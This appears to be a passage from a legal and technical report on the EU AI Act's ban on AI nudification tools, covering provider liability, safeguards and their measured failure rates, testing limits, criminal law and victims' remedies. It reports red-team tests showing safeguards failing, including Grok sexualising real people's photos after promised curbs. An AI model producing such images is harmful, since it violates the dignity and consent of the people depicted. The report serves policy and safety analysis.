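A developer who builds an app on an open-weight model and offers it under their own name is the provider of a new AI system. They must meet the whole test, whatever the model's publisher did. If the model can generate nudes and the app lets users upload photos, the developer needs safeguards. A licence that forbids sexual deepfakes can't replace those safeguards, because it doesn't stop the app from making the images.

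Conversely, an app can be lawful even if its underlying model has no protection, provided the app's own filters and restrictions work and users can't easily reach the model directly.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that a developer who removes a model's original safeguards should be liable instead of the model's provider. Köver writes that the new rules adopted this idea and treat the modified system as a separate new development. Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 states this explicitly, but the definition of a provider has the same effect if the developer goes on to supply the modified system. Both the developer and the original company may have broken the ban if the original company supplied a full system whose safeguards were trivial to remove.

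### Suppliers outside the EU

The ban applies to a foreign company as soon as it places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there, even if it has no office in Europe. INHOPE cautions that the Act does not automatically bind companies in European countries outside the EU. A Swiss company, for example, has to comply if it offers its generator in Germany, but not if it serves only Swiss customers.

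It is less obvious when a website is on the EU market, because almost any website is accessible from the EU. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems, a product offered online counts as being on the EU market if the seller targets users in the EU, and accessibility alone is not enough. Relevant signs include the site's languages and the payment methods it accepts. A nudifier with a German version and prices in euros is therefore on the EU market, wherever its operator lives. A site entirely in Korean that accepts only Korean bank transfers probably is not, even if someone in Paris uses it.

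Because the AI Act focuses on the EU market, a company in Germany that offered a nudifier only to customers in Brazil would probably not be "placing it on the market" as the Act uses the term. It could still be breaking German or Brazilian law.

The AI Act also covers foreign providers and deployers if the output of their system is used in the EU. This rule adds little to the nudifier ban for suppliers, because Article 5 prohibits them only from placing a system on the market or putting it into service. It could matter more for a foreign studio that uses AI to make a sexual fake for a client in the EU.

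### Systems launched before 2 December 2026

The ban has no grace period for older systems. But "placing on the market" refers to the first time a system becomes available in the EU, so the operator of a nudifier launched in 2024 could argue that this happened when it was still legal.

The argument is unlikely to succeed. In recital 39, which deals with high-risk systems, lawmakers wrote that further units of an existing model "may continue to be placed on the market" during the grace period. This implies that a company places each unit on the market separately. On that view, every new download or subscription after 2 December is a new act of supply. The operator's reading would also exempt nearly every nudifier that prompted the ban, which can't be what lawmakers intended.

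The ban is harder to apply to copies that customers downloaded before 2 December. If the software runs entirely on the customer's computer, the provider may have nothing left to supply or control. But most of the services Köver describes work through a website, where the operator keeps generating the images and can turn the system off.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, add to its guidelines on the older prohibited practices, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The European Commission (2025) issued the earlier guidelines under Article 96(1)(b) of the AI Act, which requires guidelines on how the prohibitions work in practice.

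The Commission's announcement describes the draft only in general terms, as explaining how the bans apply. The Commission may change the draft after the consultation. The final version would help suppliers most by distinguishing a downloadable model from a system and giving examples of modifications that count as significant.

Even the final guidelines will not be law. The European Commission calls the existing ones non-binding. But member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties, so a company that followed them carefully would have a good argument against a heavy fine, though it could still receive one.

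The timing is hard to defend. Companies had to finish adapting their systems by the same day on which the Commission published its draft.

### Are "reasonable" and "adequate" too vague?

Companies face very large fines under a standard that Article 5 does not define. Under a basic principle of EU law, people should be able to tell from a rule what they can be punished for, but a provider cannot tell from the article or its recitals how many failures are too many. At the rate Grok was posting images in early January, one prohibited image in every 1,000 would mean about 4,400 of them in nine days, though the same failure rate may sound like a good result for a small photo app.

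The usual objection to a fixed list of measures is that it would soon go out of date. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, who also wanted clear liability, point out that users use forums to discuss new ways around safeguards. They asked for reasonable safeguards that providers continuously review and extend, rather than a closed list. A list could also let a provider install every measure on it, discover that users were still making fake nudes, and claim to be fully compliant.

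This is a convincing reason not to list filters in the law, but a less convincing one for having no measurable target at all. The Commission could describe how to test a generator and what failure rate it would consider too high for different kinds of service, and it could update that advice much more easily than lawmakers could amend Article 5. The Act provides for harmonised standards for high-risk systems, but not for the prohibitions.

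The vagueness matters mainly to companies whose safeguards sometimes fail despite a serious effort, and makes little difference to a nudifier site or a chatbot that undresses people in photos on request. Until there are final guidelines or court rulings, the best protection for companies making that effort is probably to keep good test records and fix reported problems quickly.

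## Can the required safeguards prevent these images?

Safeguards can stop most attempts to make these images on a service that runs its own model, but none tested so far has stopped every attempt. They are much weaker once people can download the model, because whoever runs it can remove them. The ban requires safeguards to be reasonable and adequate rather than perfect, so how often each one fails and how many lawful pictures it blocks both matter.

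### How an image model makes a fake nude

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to millions of captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text.

It can also do this to one part of an existing photo. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) explains that many nudifiers work this way, whereas older face-swapping tools changed the face and kept the body.

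An editing function that can undress a person in a photo can also remove a stranger from a holiday photo or change the colour of a coat. A provider that wants to keep those other uses has to control what the model can generate, what users can ask for or what the service shows them.

People can try to protect their own photos by adding noise that is too faint to see but is meant to spoil later edits. Qiwei and colleagues tested four such methods on 648 computer-generated people. Only one worked well, and only when the protection exactly matched the later edit. Nobody posting a photo can arrange that, so for now prevention depends on the providers.

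### Cleaning the training data

The earliest safeguard in recital 12 is to remove sexual pictures from the training data so that the model has fewer examples to learn from. Developers mostly do this with classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, because the collections are too large for people to check.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *No Safe Dose* by training the same model on collections with different shares of unsafe images. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to draw out unsafe content. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the output was unsafe. When they removed every training image their classifier had flagged, 16.6% of the output was still unsafe.

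Cleaning the training data helps less from a more realistic starting point. The original collection was only 1.2% unsafe, and the model trained on it produced 20.6% unsafe images. "Unsafe" also included violence, weapons and hate, so none of these figures is a rate of fake nudes. However, cleaning had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content.

A model can apparently combine details from harmless pictures into a harmful one, which would explain why even stricter cleaning only reduced the rate to 13.6%. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the cleaned model a little further on entirely safe pictures, its rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, so a company that customises a cleaned model has to test it again.

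Cleaning the training data had no measurable effect on picture quality, and it need not remove many images. *MONET* (2026), a large open collection of training images, dropped a picture if any of several classifiers flagged it. Its safety filters removed 2.1% of the images in total, including some harmless ones.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. Searches for three nudity-related terms returned 128 results for the generation trained on filtered data, but more than 179,000 and more than 300,000 for the other two. Users may have had other reasons to avoid the filtered models, so the filtering probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

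Sexual images of children need a different approach, because a model may combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult nudity. Child safety groups therefore recommend removing children from any training data that includes adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, compared more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children. The best method found 94% of them, which would still leave millions in a collection of billions of images.

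Creţu and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data and tested them with a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. It took at most 12 prompts to get such a picture with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. The filtered models were also worse at drawing playgrounds and young women. That is a serious drawback for a method that, according to the researchers, gives limited protection on closed models and none on open ones.

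### Training a model to refuse

An image model on its own can't decline a request in words as a chatbot can, so developers train it further until it draws something harmless when a prompt asks for nudity. Researchers call this unlearning.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) compares several unlearning methods on 200 prompts, with 20 random starting points for each. A nudity classifier flagged 2,700 of the original model's 4,000 images. Five existing methods reduced this to between 212 and 686, and the paper's new variants reduced it to between 18 and 276. The comparison favors the new variants because the same classifier also guided their training.

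The random starting points matter because a user can run the same prompt again. One of the existing methods failed on 3.5% of images when the researchers tried each prompt once, but on 6.3% over 20 tries. A provider that tests each prompt only once may underestimate how often its safeguards fail for users who try repeatedly.

Those tests started from text, but the ban is mostly about edited photos, which Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) also covers. The company, which makes open-weight image models, hired an outside firm to try about 3,800 prompts on its own models and competitors'. Some prompts asked the model to undress a person in an uploaded photo, and human reviewers judged the results. Refusal training reduced failures by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the company's models. But the company published failure rates only relative to the worst model in the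 test, so it is unclear how many attempts still succeeded.

Refusal training also helps on hosted services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares two modes on prompts designed to break the company's rules. Before any filtering, 22.0% of the images generated in the standard mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures.

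Safeguards may also make a model refuse harmless requests. The benchmark *OVERT* (2025) tests for this with harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones. If a provider reports only its success against harmful prompts, readers can't tell how often its model refuses harmless ones.

### Checking prompts and finished images

A hosted service can check the request before the model starts and the picture before the user sees it. Checking the request takes little compute, but the harm may not be obvious from the wording. Checking the picture can catch a nude generated from an innocent-looking request.

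OpenAI's figures show why a service needs to check both prompts and images. In the test, the standard mode of Images 2.0 produced 685 images that broke the rules. The prompt check caught 77.2% of them, the image check caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%, which left 27. In the thinking mode, the two checks together caught only 87.5%, perhaps because the images that remained were harder to judge. In both modes, about 99% of all attempts ended safely.

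These figures cover every kind of forbidden content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives separate results for sexual content. An unsafe image reached the user in 0.52% of attempts with one version of the model and 1.04% with another, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. The percentages are consistent with one, two and four failures in a test of only 193 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them, and the real rates could easily be several times higher or lower.

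OpenAI also relied on its own automated grader, so an image that the grader wrongly passed would not count as a failure. Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that the filters blocked.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a less systematic test, but on real photos. Nine reporters tried Grok after X had announced its January limits, and it still sexualised pictures of people, even when the reporters warned that those people did not consent. Similar systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused such requests, according to Particle.news' *Reuters Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Sexualized Images Despite Claimed Limits*, so the technology for refusing them was evidently available. However, many of Grok's pictures showed skimpy outfits, which the ban would not necessarily cover.

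The classifiers behind these checks sometimes miss nudity and sometimes flag it where there is none. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a common nudity detector made both errors, missing 11.94% of the nudity even in a set of fairly simple generated images.

Classifiers' scores also depend heavily on the test. The score combines the share of sexual images a classifier finds with how often its alarms are right. Google reported a score of 64.2% on sexual images for ShieldGemma 2, its open classifier, while *KidsNanny* (2026) reports 76.68% from a retest on 1,054 images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* notes that companies that buy a classifier usually can't see the vendor's error rates.

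A provider can make a classifier stricter, but it will then block more medical drawings, classical paintings and swimwear adverts. Even a perfect nudity detector could not separate banned images from permitted ones, because it would not detect whether the woman in the picture is a real person or has consented.

### Usage limits, abuse detection and reports

Usage limits remove a risky function or restrict who can use it. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted uploads of all videos and of images showing photorealistic people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. This is a strong protection against nudifying a photo, since the user can't supply one, but it also blocks harmless uses such as animating a picture of one's grandmother. No published test seems to measure how many sexual fakes such limits prevent on video models.

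Abuse detection looks at what a user does over time, which matters because repeated attempts can get past a safeguard that rarely fails. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Creţu and colleagues use this probability to measure how hard a model is to misuse. If *r* is 1%, a user has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 attempts. Suspending the account after the fifth attempt reduces that chance to about 5%.

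Companies find known abuse images among uploads by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes. A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, so OpenAI also uses a classifier to detect new material, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. The video company Runway does the same, and its *Our Approach to Child Safety* warns users of a permanent ban and, where appropriate, a report to the American centre for missing and exploited children. A false alarm can therefore harm an innocent user much more than a blocked picture would. Monitoring also requires the company to inspect private uploads.

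The last safeguard is to let people report misuse and then fix the cause. This depends on somebody discovering the misuse, and reports often go unanswered even when the image is public. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes research in which platforms were often slow to respond to reports of intimate image abuse, and many victims never heard back. Providers will probably learn about failures earlier from their own tests and outside researchers than from complaints.

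### Hosted services and downloaded weights

The provider of a hosted service controls every copy of the model, so if a filter fails, the provider can change it for all users the next day. The publisher of downloadable weights has much less control.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean training data and refusal training | The provider can replace the model | They come with the copy, but further training can weaken them |
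| Prompt and image checks | The provider runs and updates them | They work only if the person running the model keeps them |
| Usage limits and abuse detection | They apply to each account | The publisher sees no accounts or uploads |
| Correction | It reaches all users at once | It reaches only people who install the new version |

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't withdraw every copy of a model after finding a weakness. It supplies filters with its open-weight models, and the licences for the most capable ones require users to apply those filters. The company also asks websites to remove services that misuse its models. A licence may influence an established business, but it is unlikely to have much effect on someone running a nudification app anonymously.

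For open weights, protection the developer trains into the model is therefore the most durable kind, but it is not permanent. Creţu and colleagues found that further training could bring back a concept even after perfect filtering. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make such changes harder but did not measure this. More resistant methods may be possible, since *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images.

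Much of the abuse already relies on open models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) analyses 24,105 items from a board on the forum 4chan over 41 days and reports that open-source models with inadequate safeguards dominated production and that most targets were not celebrities. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) counted nearly 200 nudifying programs that people without technical skills could use within minutes. At least two of the large nudifier sites that Mantzarlis examined in December sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

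Better filters at OpenAI or Google will not affect these tools. Making future open models safer would help, but the older ones remain available.

### What proof of consent can show

Filters can't detect consent, so a service that makes intimate images of real people needs another way to establish it. According to Mantzarlis, the main precaution on the big nudifier sites appears to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have permission. This confirmation doesn't prove that the person depicted consented.

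The service could also ask the user for a live selfie, have them turn their head in front of the camera, and compare their face with the uploaded photo. A match would make it likely that the person in the photo is taking part. This would stop a man from uploading a colleague's picture and approving it himself, unless he could fool the camera check. If he claimed that she had agreed, the service would have to contact her and run the check with her.

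An identity document adds a name and, more importantly, a date of birth. A selfie alone is poor evidence that someone is 18 rather than 17, and that difference is decisive for a sexual image. But the document is useful only if the service also compares it with a live face, because people can borrow or steal documents.

None of this shows that the person agreed freely, because a violent partner could be standing behind the camera during the selfie. The person also has to approve the particular image, and for a group photo, everyone the edit undresses would have to go through the same procedure.

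Face matching intrudes on privacy even when it works. To reject a photo of a stranger, the service first has to analyse her face without her consent. It could reduce the risk by comparing the two pictures immediately and deleting the face data. Under Recital 12, however, the provider should be able to demonstrate consent, so some record has to remain. A separate company could check identity and give the image service only a signed confirmation of the person's age, the match and the approved image. A leak from either company would then expose less.

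### Why testing is difficult

The obvious way to test a safeguard is to upload a photo of a real person and ask the system to undress them. A tester can't properly do this with a stranger's photo, because if the safeguard fails, the test produces the image it was supposed to prevent. A tester working in a professional role could also break the ban on deployers.

Many researchers therefore use synthetic people instead of real ones. Qiwei and colleagues did so because they believed the procedure could harm real people even with their informed consent. Mantzarlis tested ten nudifier sites with an AI-generated face.

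Testing a system with an invented face has a serious weakness, because a realistic nude of an invented adult is lawful. If the system accepts the picture, the provider can say that it would have recognised and refused a real person. If the system refuses, the reason may be that it detected a mark showing that the picture is AI-generated. The test is still useful for a site that never tries to find out who is in the photo, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a site tries.

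*Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves or colleagues. Such photos show how a system treats real faces, but nine reporters can't provide the range of ages, skin tones and body types that a thorough test needs.

Testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is even harder, because consent cannot make the test lawful. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally train or test on CSAM, so their results can't show whether a model produces it. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, lists exhaustive testing as an unsolved problem for the same reason. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises companies to use lawful substitutes where they can't test directly. For example, asking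 for an image of a child wearing glasses tests whether a model can combine two ideas, but the model might handle a sexual request differently.

Recital 13 allows such tests in the EU only where national law provides a defence. In a November 2025 letter about the *Crime and Policing Bill*, the British Home Office minister Hanson (2025) proposed a more explicit solution, a "technology testing defence" covering CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The defence was meant for authorised testers, who faced "significant legal jeopardy" at the time, according to the government's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The United States had no federal protection for companies or researchers who test models for CSAM, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

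### Would donated photos help?

Mantzarlis suggests two ways for regulators to test nudifiers properly. They could get full access to how the sites process uploaded images, or use real photos that people donate for testing, under a legal safe harbour, which is a rule that protects people from liability if they stay within set conditions.

Donated photos would remove the main weakness of invented faces. Adults could agree to a specific series of tests. An authority could recruit a varied group and keep the pictures secret so that providers couldn't prepare for them. The testers' legal protection would have to cover both their handling of the images and claims that they broke a site's terms of use.

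The donors consented, so the fake nude is consensual, which slightly complicates the result. But if the provider never received proof of this, the test still shows that its system will make a fake nude of a real person without checking for consent.

The bigger problem is that the operator of an anonymous nudifier can keep a donor's photo together with the fake nude, and a safe harbour for testers would not recover them. An established company can promise to delete the pictures and face penalties if it doesn't. Qiwei and colleagues' concern about harm despite consent therefore applies most strongly to anonymous nudifiers.

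The risk is often unnecessary for those sites, because their advertising may already be enough to prove a breach. Donated photos would be more useful for testing general image generators, whose legality under the ban depends on their safeguards. They can't be used to test for images of children, because consent is no defence there.

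## What happens to the maker of a fake image, and what can the person depicted do?

Someone who makes a sexual fake of a real person breaks the EU's ban only if they do so intentionally and not in a purely private capacity. Most users of nudifiers are private individuals, so what happens to them depends on national criminal law, which still differs a lot between member states. The person depicted has several ways to get the image removed, but EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove it. A complaint under the AI Act concerns the tool and doesn't remove the image.

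### When using a tool breaks the ban

Article 5(1a)(b) prohibits deployers from using an AI system only if they do so "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the prohibited material. Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists three ways they might do this: using a tool that lacks proper safeguards, getting around a tool's safeguards, or misusing a lawful tool built for other purposes. The deployer's liability therefore does not depend on the quality of the provider's safeguards.

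An authority has to prove the purpose, and the prompts will usually be the best evidence. If a film studio asks for a beach scene and the generator adds an actress's bare breasts, that is an accident and does not break Article 5. Running the same prompt 20 more times to get more of these pictures would be deliberate. Publishing the accidental picture would not break Article 5, but it would probably break other laws.

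It is less clear whether the ban applies when a filter blocks the attempt. The deployer had the forbidden purpose, but Article 5 refers to a system that "generates or manipulates" the material, and this one produced nothing. If an employee uses the company's image generator to undress a colleague in a photo for his own amusement, possibly neither he nor the company has broken the ban, because the company did not have that purpose and he can argue that he was acting privately. The colleague would do better to rely on employment law and the police.

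### A teenager who fakes a classmate

Nudifiers are now simple enough for children to use, as Köver points out. U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 15% of American public high school students knew of an AI-generated intimate image of someone at their school. In another survey a year later, 6% of young people said someone had targeted them in this way.

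If a 16-year-old boy uploads a classmate's photo to a nudifier at home, unpaid and not on behalf of an organisation, the AI Act's exception for personal activity applies, so no authority can fine him under the Act. The same is true of an adult who does this with a photo of a neighbour or a former girlfriend.

The exclusion may not cover the boy if he sells fakes to other pupils, because his activity then starts to look commercial. Posting the picture on an open website is a harder case. Elsewhere the Act refers to "purely personal" activity, and in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice decided, under data protection law, that publishing personal data to an unlimited audience on the internet is not purely personal. An authority could apply that reasoning here. But the ban applies to the moment he used the tool, and he may not have decided to post the picture until later.

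There is a reasonable case for leaving private users out of the ban. Market surveillance authorities check products and companies, and a law with fines of up to €35 million is poorly suited to dealing with a pupil. But this means the ban doesn't cover the most typical maker of a fake nude, so criminal law has to.

### Sharing a fake of an adult

The main EU law here is Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women and domestic violence. A directive sets minimum requirements that each member state must write into its own law. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) lists the "non-consensual sharing of intimate or manipulated material" as a criminal offence, alongside others such as cyber stalking and cyber flashing. States must set a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison.

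For manipulated material, the directive requires an offence only if all of these conditions are met:

- The person who made the material intentionally made it accessible to the public online.
- It makes someone appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities.
- That person did not consent.
- The conduct is likely to cause that person serious harm.

States must also criminalise threatening to publish such material in order to coerce someone, even if the threat is never carried out.

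These conditions leave large gaps. Making a fake and keeping it is not an offence under the directive, and sending it to one friend probably isn't either. A large group chat may count as public, however, because lawmakers explained that the material only has to be able to reach a number of people.

The condition about sexual activity is the strangest one, because a nudifier's basic product is a picture of a woman standing naked. Another part of the directive covers publishing images of a person's intimate parts, but it does not mention manipulated images, and in a fake those parts are invented. A court could still apply it to a fake nude, since viewers see what looks like the person's body. The AI Act's ban avoids the problem by covering both nudity and sexual activity, and member states can do the same in their criminal law.

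States have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law, The Brussels Times reported in November (*EU calls for urgent action as one in three women face violence*, 2026). A country without such an offence in December 2026 has therefore not yet missed the deadline.

Some countries acted earlier. In January, Plataforma Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese women's rights organisation, named France, Germany and Spain as examples of states with specific offences, while others relied on general privacy or defamation law. However, a specific offence for real intimate images does not necessarily cover fakes. France has had an offence for sexual deepfakes since 2024, with up to three years in prison if the maker publishes them online. In October 2025, Italy introduced a prison term of one to five years for spreading deceptive AI-altered images or voices that cause unjust harm. Denmark has a broader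 bill that would protect people's faces and voices in general, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

These laws have not solved the problem where they exist. Shultz and colleagues write that the people responsible are often difficult to identify and that the tools and websites remain, or possibly go underground. This is a reason to act against the tools as well, but the offences are still needed because only criminal law can deal with a private user who has done serious harm.

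### Sharing or keeping a fake of a child

Much stricter rules apply if the classmate is under 18. *Directive 2011/93/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) includes realistic images in what it still calls child pornography. Its article on *Offences concerning child pornography* requires a maximum sentence of at least three years for producing such material and at least two years for supplying it. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone else saw the picture or that it was likely to cause harm.

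So the 16-year-old may commit a serious crime without showing the picture to anyone. But member states may choose not to punish people who produce realistic images and keep them solely for private use, provided they used no real abuse material and there is no risk of the images spreading. Lawmakers wrote this exception in 2011, long before nudifiers, and it is a poor fit for them because the website's operator also receives the picture, which creates a risk that it will spread, and the tool's developer may have trained the model on real abuse images.

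How a young offender is treated also depends on national law. In Germany, for example, children under 14 are not criminally responsible, and older teenagers come under youth criminal law, which emphasizes education over punishment.

The table shows what the two directives require states to punish when someone makes a fake sex scene of a classmate without her consent. The middle column gives the minimum states must have in place by June 2027.

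| What the maker does | The classmate is an adult | The classmate is under 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps it on his phone | No offence required | An offence, unless the state exempts private material |
| Sends it to one friend | Probably no offence required | An offence |
| Posts it on an open website | An offence if serious harm is likely | An offence |
| Threatens to post it unless she sends him real nudes | An offence if serious harm is likely | An offence |

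The two directives overlap when the person depicted is a minor. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines this overlap. For a published fake of a 17-year-old, a prosecutor may be able to choose between an offence based on consent and harm and a more serious one based on age. If the prosecutor chooses the age-based offence, a teenage defendant could be convicted of producing CSAM.

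On 22 June 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a revision of the 2011 directive. According to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026), the revision explicitly criminalises both the use of technology to generate CSAM and AI systems for producing it, and gives victims a right to claim full compensation. The offence covers designing, adapting, distributing and supplying such systems, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026). A developer could then face a criminal conviction as well as the consequences under the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that the deal also raises maximum penalties for several crimes and gives victims much longer to report abuse.

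The deal was provisional and needed formal adoption by both institutions. Member states then have to change their own laws, so for now police still apply national laws based on the 2011 directive.

### Punishing the same conduct twice

A professional can face both a fine under the AI Act and a criminal trial, as could happen to a freelance photographer who uses AI to make a fake sex video of a client and posts it. According to recital 15, states must then respect *ne bis in idem*, the rule against trying or punishing a person twice for the same conduct.

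The rule matters only if the AI Act penalty is criminal in nature. A penalty that national law calls administrative can still be criminal, because EU courts also consider its purpose and severity. A large fine meant to punish would probably count as criminal. Even then, the Court of Justice allows two sets of proceedings in limited circumstances, for instance if the law makes the combination foreseeable, the authorities coordinate closely and the total penalty is proportionate.

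The photographer might also dispute what counts as the same conduct. Making the video breaks the AI Act, but the crime is usually publishing it. If he made it in March and posted it in June, a court may well treat these as two separate acts.

The rule protects each person separately, so an authority can fine the operator of a nudifier and a criminal court can convict the user. It doesn't affect the boy in the earlier example, because he can't be fined under the AI Act.

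### Getting the image removed

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a forum and doesn't know who made it should first save the web address and a dated screenshot, because the post may disappear before anyone investigates. If the picture shows a child, it is safer to save only the address and report it to the police or a hotline, since keeping a copy may itself be an offence.

The fastest step for the person depicted is usually to send the platform a notice under the Digital Services Act (DSA), giving the image's exact web address and explaining why it is illegal. The platform must decide in a timely and diligent way and tell them the result, but the DSA sets no deadline in hours or days. If a larger platform refuses to act, they can use its internal complaint system or go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to issue a non-binding decision.

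A takedown notice only gets the copy at one address removed, and even quick removal may not stop it from spreading. In a Romanian case, an anonymous user posted an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The website took it down less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it.

The free service StopNCII can help the person depicted limit the spread of further copies. It creates a digital fingerprint of the picture on their own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating companies, which can look for matches. It doesn't cover websites that haven't joined, and those are often the ones that specialise in this material.

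### Data protection claims

She can also ask the website to erase the picture under the GDPR. The site has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex, so this route is slower than a good platform's reporting system. If the site refuses or ignores her, she can complain to a data protection authority, which must update her within three months. The authority can order erasure and impose a fine. A court can award her compensation, including for distress.

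The Romanian case considerably strengthened this route. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the website was itself responsible for the personal data in its users' adverts. The website must identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them, and refuse them unless the advertiser is the person concerned or can show that person's explicit consent. It could not avoid these duties by arguing that it only hosted the advert.

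The judgment concerned an online marketplace, so it is uncertain how far courts will extend it to forums and pornography sites. If they apply it to such a site, a woman would have a claim against the site even when the person who uploaded the picture is anonymous. But winning in court would do little for her if the site's operator is unknown.

### The police and the courts

A police report is often the only practical way to find an anonymous maker. Investigators can demand account data from a platform and search a suspect's phone for copies. They can do this only if national law makes the act an offence, and an investigation can easily take months, particularly if the data are abroad. A report doesn't get the picture taken down by itself, so it makes sense to notify the platform at the same time.

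The 2024 directive should also help here. It requires states to ensure that published material of this kind is removed promptly, including by letting authorities issue binding removal orders to hosting services. States must have these measures in place by June 2027, the same deadline as for the criminal offences. "Promptly" again sets no specific number of hours.

If the person depicted knows who made the fake, she can sue under national law. In urgent cases, some courts will take only days or weeks to order the maker to stop distributing the picture, while a claim for damages can take years. If the maker is a pupil, whether his parents have to pay depends on national law.

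The person depicted can also sue a platform. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law allows national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful content, and in some cases equivalent versions, without a new notice for each one. This is a big advantage over the notice procedure, but a lawsuit costs money and she has to describe the picture in detail to strangers.

### What a complaint under the AI Act can achieve

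The ban lets individuals and organisations, including the person depicted, complain to the competent authority about a prohibited system or enforce the ban directly in court, according to the European Commission. A complaint can lead to a fine and to the tool's withdrawal from the EU market, but it will not get the image deleted, and the person depicted does not receive the fine.

She also has to know which tool the maker used, and she can rarely tell this from the finished image. She may learn it from a watermark, a confession or the police. But an organisation that monitors nudifiers can complain about a website without tracing any particular image to it.

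The Act sets no deadline for deciding an individual complaint. However, if a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

Going directly to court is more uncertain. The Act does not itself give a right to compensation, so a claimant has to find a suitable claim in national law and show that the defendant's tool harmed her. A court order against the tool would probably be easier to get than damages. No court has yet decided such a case.

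For most victims, then, the AI Act complaint is the least urgent step. It mainly helps other people, since it may stop the tool from being used again.

### How the United States and the United Kingdom compare

American and British laws take different approaches to nudification tools, the making of fake images and their removal. Much of the British law in the table applies only to England and Wales.

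| Target | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool | Ban on supply, with fines | No general federal ban, but some state laws | Criminal offences in the Crime and Policing legislation |
| Making a fake of an adult | Banned for deployers, and otherwise left to national law | No general federal offence, but a crime in some states | A crime, even if nobody shares the image |
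| Removal | No fixed deadline | 48 hours after a valid request | 48 hours after a report |

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline.

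The Act does not ban nudifiers, so action against the tools has come mainly from the states. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or illegal sexual deepfakes. This is far narrower than the EU's ban, because it does not cover general image generators with poor safeguards, which are also made for other purposes. California has focused on the businesses that support the tools. Its law lets victims sue those who knowingly assist, and it can apply to companies that keep providing services to a nudifier after a warning. Shultz and colleagues recommend similar duties in the EU for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars.

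Apple and Google prohibit nudifiers in their terms, but those terms do not replace a law. According to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, three US senators wrote to both companies and Meta in November 2026 about research on nudify apps advertised on Meta's services. The research found that the apps were widely available in app stores and had made more than $100 million. Some developers add the undressing function in an update after the app has passed review.

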